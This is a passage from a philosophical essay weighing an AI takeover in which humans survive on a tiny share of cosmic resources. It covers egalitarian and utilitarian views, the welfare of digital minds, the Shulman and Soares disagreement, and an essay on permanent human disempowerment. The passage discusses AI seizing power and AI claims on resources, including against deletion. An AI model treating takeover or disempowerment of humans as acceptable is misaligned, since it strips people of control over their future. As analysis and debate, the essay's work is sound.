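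Hume defends equality for a different reason, that unequal division takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds for the rich. Abundance weakens this reason. If humans are nearly satisfied and the AI isn't, an extra star may even add more satisfaction for the AI than for humans. But Temkin's and Steiner's objections don't depend on how much anyone would enjoy the extra wealth.

An equal division depends on who counts. If only humans count, they are owed all the stars, and a trillionth is far less than their share. If AIs count equally and there are about twenty of them for every star, a trillionth is an equal share for humans, because each human and each AI would have about a twentieth of a star. But a star like the Sun could power nearly 2 × 10²⁵ minds that use 20 watts each. If every star had that many AIs, humans with a trillionth would have about 10²⁴ times their equal share. An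 egalitarian therefore has to decide which AIs have a claim before calling a trillionth too small.

Valuing equality for its own sake also faces a standard objection. If all the AI's galaxies burned out, humans and the AI would be more equal, but no human would be better off. This kind of egalitarian has to say that the loss would be an improvement in at least one respect.

### What happens among the other stars

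Even a perfectly fair division could leave the future mostly worthless. On a linear moral view such as total utilitarianism, a human paradise that uses a trillionth of the cosmic endowment can provide at most a trillionth of the possible value.

The table gives the total value of the future on such a view, with 1 as the best possible. It assumes, generously, that humans use their own share perfectly.

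| What the AI does with its stars | Humans have a trillionth | Humans have half |
|---|---|---|
| Runs machinery that experiences nothing | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 |
| Creates a millionth of the possible happiness per star | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| Creates as much happiness per star as possible | 1 | 1 |
| Creates misery that outweighs a millionth of that happiness | −10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |

The division between humans and AI makes no difference if the AI uses its stars as well as humans would, but otherwise it determines nearly everything about how good the outcome is. In the bottom row, the misery outweighs the human paradise by a factor of a million.

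People with linear moral views should therefore care much more about what the AI values than about whether humans keep a small holding. If the alternative is machinery that experiences nothing, raising the chance of the best future by one in a billion is worth 2,000 times as much as raising humans' chance of keeping a trillionth of the resources from 50% to 100%. On this view, a human dictator who owned every galaxy and left them all unused would do as much damage as an indifferent AI.

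Many people reject linear views. In their essay on digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom discuss the *person-affecting* view, which Jan Narveson summed up by saying that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, an empty galaxy harms nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist. But the strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to accept. Some philosophers who see no duty to create happy lives still think it is wrong to create miserable ones, so they could accept an AI leaving its galaxies empty but would object if it filled them with suffering.

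### What people say they care about

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman and Soares disagreed about which of these concerns most people share. Shulman said most people care far more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He argued that if AI would probably spare them, telling them that everyone will almost certainly die would be deceptive, particularly coming from someone whose main concern is the endowment. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

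Soares replied that he does expect people to die in the ordinary sense. He agreed that he shouldn't say "die" if he meant that humans would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology. He also disputed Shulman's account of what people want. Many say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, but he guessed they would realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

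Neither Shulman nor Soares cited data. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between peace and losing 80% was greater than the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone. When told that a surviving humanity would go on to have an extremely good future, most gave the opposite answer. These results fit Shulman's view of people's first reactions and Soares's guess about what they would think on reflection. But the study was about human extinction, and people might mind losing the galaxies less if humans were still living comfortably in a small part of the universe.

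Christiano and Greenblatt both think AIs might well spare humans, but neither considers the stakes low. Christiano said in the same discussion that he cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilisation, not only about whether people die. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that even a takeover without extinction would probably make the future much less good. Partly for that reason, he thinks most people's plans shouldn't depend much on whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. That is reasonable for someone who cares mostly about the long-term future, but a parent who mainly wants their children to live would care enormously about the difference.

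### If AIs can benefit too

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the worry that it is selfish to object when AIs get nearly everything, since AIs may have interests of their own. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about other kinds of minds too, and consider it a great tragedy that AIs would probably not fulfil those wider values.

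Shulman and Bostrom suggest that AIs could be *super-beneficiaries*, beings far more efficient than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. In one of their illustrations, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Digital minds might also enjoy life more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our pains stronger than our pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as our worst pains. A digital mind could also use more hardware to think faster, so a richer one could fit more experience into each year, nearly in proportion to its wealth, until it approached the limits of the technology.

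They then compare three ways to divide everything:

| Division | How good it is for a total utilitarian | How good it is from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | Far below the best | The best |
| All to super-beneficiaries | The best | Disastrous |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" favours making a compromise more likely, in which humans get 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest, partly because people are unsure which moral view is right. That share is much more generous than a trillionth and would give each person about five million stars. On a strict utilitarian view, the compromise would lose only a ten-thousandth of the possible value, but that is still the happiness that 4 × 10¹⁶ stars could have supported.

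A compromise could be hard to justify once the digital minds existed. On a simple utilitarian view, humans should then give the digital minds everything, and die out if they themselves were no longer useful. Even under an equal basic income, payments would fall below what a human needs to stay alive if there were enough digital minds. If money went wherever it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

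Humans could claim special treatment, much as countries give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar reasoning to defend oppression, and add that AIs who worked among us might be closer to us than human strangers are. They think protecting humans could still be defensible as a practical compromise, and point out that societies already look after minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

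To make the protection last, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it. It is unclear how much the minds' agreement would be worth, since their designers would have built it in. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that giving AIs particular motives is not generally wrong, but that engineered consent may not be enough to protect an AI.

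### Whether this AI is one of them

The compromise gives nearly all resources to minds that would benefit greatly from them. An AI that seized power might not be such a mind, and might not create any. Bostrom and Shulman think a computer could in principle be conscious, but say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are. If an AI has no experiences and builds nothing that has any, then on views that tie welfare to experience, no one benefits from the galaxies humans lose.

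Consciousness matters less under other theories of welfare. If a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might benefit from every extra galaxy, even if it feels nothing. Some philosophers don't count satisfying a preference as a benefit if the preference seems unreasonable, such as an obsession with counting all the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. They might exclude the AI's preference for the same reason.

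An AI with welfare still might not need much. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied and has no claim to a galaxy. Even an AI that did benefit from more resources could be very inefficient at turning them into wellbeing. If a mind's wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources it uses, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would produce more. An AI that chose its computers for some other purpose would be unlikely to end up with the most efficient size.

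Most AIs today are in the position of Hume's weak creatures, because they can do little to stop humans from deleting them. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories on which humans could claim a large share because of their bargaining power, and say that such reasoning comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right. People who dismissed AIs' interests because AIs were weak would have little basis for objecting if AIs later became more powerful and dismissed theirs.

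Abundance also makes it easier for humans to treat AIs well. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe early AIs compensation for restricting them for public safety. It could store copies of those AIs and pay them once the danger had passed, when even a generous payment would be a tiny share of human wealth.

### Comfortable without a say

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) considers it likely that humans will live very well on a small share of cosmic resources and never control more. It argues that advanced AIs would have no reason to mistreat people because they would have no practical use for them. By contrast, humans harm farm animals largely as a by-product of getting something from them. But with only a small share, people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, however good their lives were otherwise.

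Humans may survive without sharing real power even if AIs vary widely in how much they value them. An AI could give humans anything from a trillionth to a thousandth of its resources without giving them any control over the rest. A reader of the essay thinks the range is narrow, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would share real power if AIs valued them slightly more.

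According to the essay, people could live under a superintelligence without being coerced, just as they obey the laws of physics exactly without having their will overridden. But unlike physics, an AI could decide to overrule people. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Hume's weak creatures are in the same position, since they keep their possessions only by permission.

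History gives mixed evidence on how much people value self-government for its own sake. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. But many people under colonial rule also had good reason to doubt that foreigners would ever govern them well. In 1995, when Bermuda was already rich and safe, about three-quarters of voters in a referendum rejected independence from Britain. However, they made that choice themselves and could hold another vote, while humans under an AI that had seized power could do neither.

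The disempowerment essay predicts that superintelligences will govern even if humans succeed in building AIs that share their aims. Good outcomes would then also involve handing over the daily work of government. People could still help choose the AIs' aims, which would affect the galaxies as well as their own lives. A vote on local matters would be a poor substitute for that choice, since greater wealth doesn't bring more authority over shared decisions.

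The essay proposes delaying superintelligence, perhaps for a thousand years. If AIs would give humans only a tiny share of the endowment within ten years, humanity might get far more by waiting. A thousand-year delay would lose only one part in 5 million of the endowment, so someone with a linear moral view who expected an AI to waste the rest should accept the delay if it raised humanity's chance of directing the endowment by more than one in 5 million. One objection is that humanity could destroy itself first, but the essay argues that nearly all the serious risks over a thousand years are man-made, and that a world able to enforce such a long pause could probably control those too.

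People alive today would lose most from the delay, because they might die before a superintelligence could extend their lives. The essay notes that very few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, and takes this as a sign that most people don't seriously put a longer life ahead of humanity's future. But many may doubt that cryonics works. A patient who would be content with a single moon could reasonably prefer a good chance of getting one soon to waiting a thousand years for the galaxies.
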